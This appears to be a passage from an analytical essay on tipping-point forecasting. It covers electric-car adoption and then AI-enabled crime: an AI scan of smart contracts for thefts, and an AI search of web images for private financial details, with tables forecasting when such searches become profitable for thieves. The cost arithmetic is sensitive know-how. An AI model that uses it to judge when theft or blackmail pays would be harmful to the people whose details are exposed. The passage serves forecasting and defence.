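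The University of Exeter's *'Tipping point' to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* describes a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* of car sales in 32 countries from 2016 to 2023. Electric car sales were doubling every 1.0 years in China, 1.3 in the European Union and 1.7 in the United States, while sales of conventional cars had been declining since about 2019. In the years before the pandemic, fluctuations in the market share of conventional cars had become larger and slower. The researchers conclude that the shift is irreversible in China and Europe but, as the news site newmobility.news points out, they do not claim this for the United States.

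The study also forecasts when electric cars will cost no more than conventional ones. A summary by Global Tipping Points, with forecasts for medium-sized cars that exclude subsidies, had given earlier dates:

| Market | Earlier forecast | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2024 | 2025 to 2028 |
| China | 2025 | 2025 to 2028 |
| United States | 2026 | 2026 to 2030 |

The two forecasts may define parity differently, but a modest error in estimating costs can also produce a delay of this size. Suppose batteries make up a third of a car's cost and get 17% cheaper each year, the average that Lam and Mercure report for the past decade. The whole car then gets only about 6% cheaper each year. At that rate, misjudging the remaining price gap by 10% of the car's cost moves the date by more than a year and a half.

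The claim of irreversibility goes beyond the evidence. Jean-Francois Mercure, one of the researchers, also urges governments in China and Europe to intensify or at least maintain their policies so that costs keep falling. He does so partly because the researchers want a faster transition than the market alone would deliver. But as long as the policies continue, we can't tell from sales whether adoption would go on without them. According to newmobility.news, the International Energy Agency expects 23 million electric cars to sell worldwide in 2026, or 30% of all new cars. Either self-sustaining adoption or falling prices combined with continued support could produce that figure.

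Nobody knows how often these signals give false alarms in markets. To estimate the rate, researchers need many markets that did not tip, but this comparison has only one, the United States. Suppose the signal appears before three out of four real tipping points, and by chance in one out of five other markets. If one market in ten is about to tip, only 29% of the alarms would be real. Attempts in economics to find such signals before past crises have had mixed results, according to Global Tipping Points. Nearly all the evidence on cars comes from one circle of researchers around Exeter, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

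### Why the signals suit AI poorly

The method assumes that pressure on a system builds slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover from shocks. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that a very rapid push could cause a market to tip without any signal. At current rates, the price of a fixed level of AI performance would fall between 25-fold and 169-fold during a two-year window like theirs, and model releases would change AI's capabilities several times. Lam and Mercure add that economic data are often too sparse for these tests even when change is slow.

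A snapshot of many users at one moment might warn of a threshold without a long record of one market. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated systems of linked units, such as species that depend on one another or people who can infect each other. The spread between units at one moment mostly reflects permanent differences, and it failed as a warning in many networks. Subtracting each unit's earlier level worked much better. The spread of the remaining changes rose more and more steeply before the tipping point in at least 85% of the networks in eight of the ten set-ups. The method kept most of its accuracy when up to 80% of the units were missing.

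A payments company such as Ramp could try this by comparing each customer's AI spending with its 2023 level. But Bandara and colleagues tested only simulated systems that they knew would tip. Spending would also vary more across firms if only some had crossed their thresholds, even if no firm influenced another.

Analysts may learn more from sudden changes in the price or availability of AI services than from long-term statistics. When a provider has an outage or ends a free offer, analysts could measure how quickly users return to their old methods and whether they stay there. If some firms cannot return because they have dismissed their clerks or rebuilt their software, that is evidence of lock-in, which spending figures alone would not show.

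### Measuring in money

An evaluator can also test directly whether AI already pays for itself on a task. The evaluator draws a random sample of real cases, has the AI attempt all of them, and divides the value of its successes by the full cost of the attempts, including failures. The test is repeated every few months with the same sampling rule. If the logarithm of the ratio rises steadily, extending a straight line through the points shows when the ratio will reach one, the break-even point.

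The late-2025 scan of smart contracts is the clearest published example, with simulated revenue at 1.06 times the cost. It made only two finds, which is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, a 30-fold range. But because costs are falling 3.4-fold every six months, the break-even date is uncertain by only about 17 months under the formula above, so even this crude measurement gives a useful date.

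Evaluators should measure how often thefts succeed separately from how much money each success would take. They need about 100 successes to estimate the success rate to within 10%. Past thefts vary so widely in size that estimating the average amount stolen to the same precision would require roughly 150,000 thefts. Evaluators can instead take the amounts from public data, since anyone can see how much each smart contract holds.

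The sample must represent what a user or thief would face. The benchmarks built on past thefts do not, because they leave out the search. The test must also include labour. For the invoices, the ratio is the clerk's $5 divided by the AI's $6.80, or 0.74, and cheaper tokens alone would never lift it above 0.83. An evaluator who tracked only token prices would wrongly expect the ratio to cross the threshold, but running the test twice a year would show it levelling off.

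### A forecast for photo searches

One crime from the earlier trials is a good worked example because computing is nearly its whole cost. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues searched a million web images for private financial details, at a cost of $833 for each of the 12 useful finds.

If the cost has since fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year, each find would cost between $14 and $66 in December 2026. As a rough check against current prices, if the model reads 1,000 tokens per image, a million images take a billion tokens. OpenAI charged 20 cents per million tokens for its cheapest model in August 2026. At that price, the search would cost about $200, or $17 per find, assuming such a cheap model would recognise all 12 images.

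The benchmark is the average amount a thief earns per find, after paying to turn it into money. Differences between victims don't affect the decision to search, because the thief has to pay for the whole search before learning whose details the images contain. Once the average find earns more than it costs to find, everyone in the searched images is exposed at the same time, rich or poor.

Nobody has published the average amount a thief would earn per find. If one victim in fifty paid $500 to keep the details private, the average would be $10. Earnings would vary, with perhaps a tenth of thieves making more than $50 per find and a tenth making less than $2. These figures are guesses, but the cost is falling fast, which limits how far a wrong guess would shift the estimated date.

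| Average income per find | Break-even if costs fall 13-fold a year | Break-even if costs fall 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | June 2026 | February 2027 |
| $10 | February 2027 | February 2028 |
| $2 | September 2027 | February 2029 |

This search is forecast to become profitable for a typical thief between February 2027 and February 2028. The share of thieves who would profit from it would rise from 10% to 90% over 15 to 24 months. This rise would seem sudden to the police, but it would not be a jump, because the cost of the search would fall 25-fold over the same period.

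Repeating the search on a new random sample of one million images would test the forecast's cost estimate. At $10 per find, 12 finds would cost $120. The forecast is wrong if someone can run the search for less than $120 before February 2027, or if it still costs more than $120 with the cheapest adequate model after February 2028.

If the cost fell below $2 per find and a year later police and victims' helplines had seen no blackmail or theft that relied on such searches, the guess about income would probably be too high. The most likely reason would be that contacting victims and collecting the money costs more than the victims pay.
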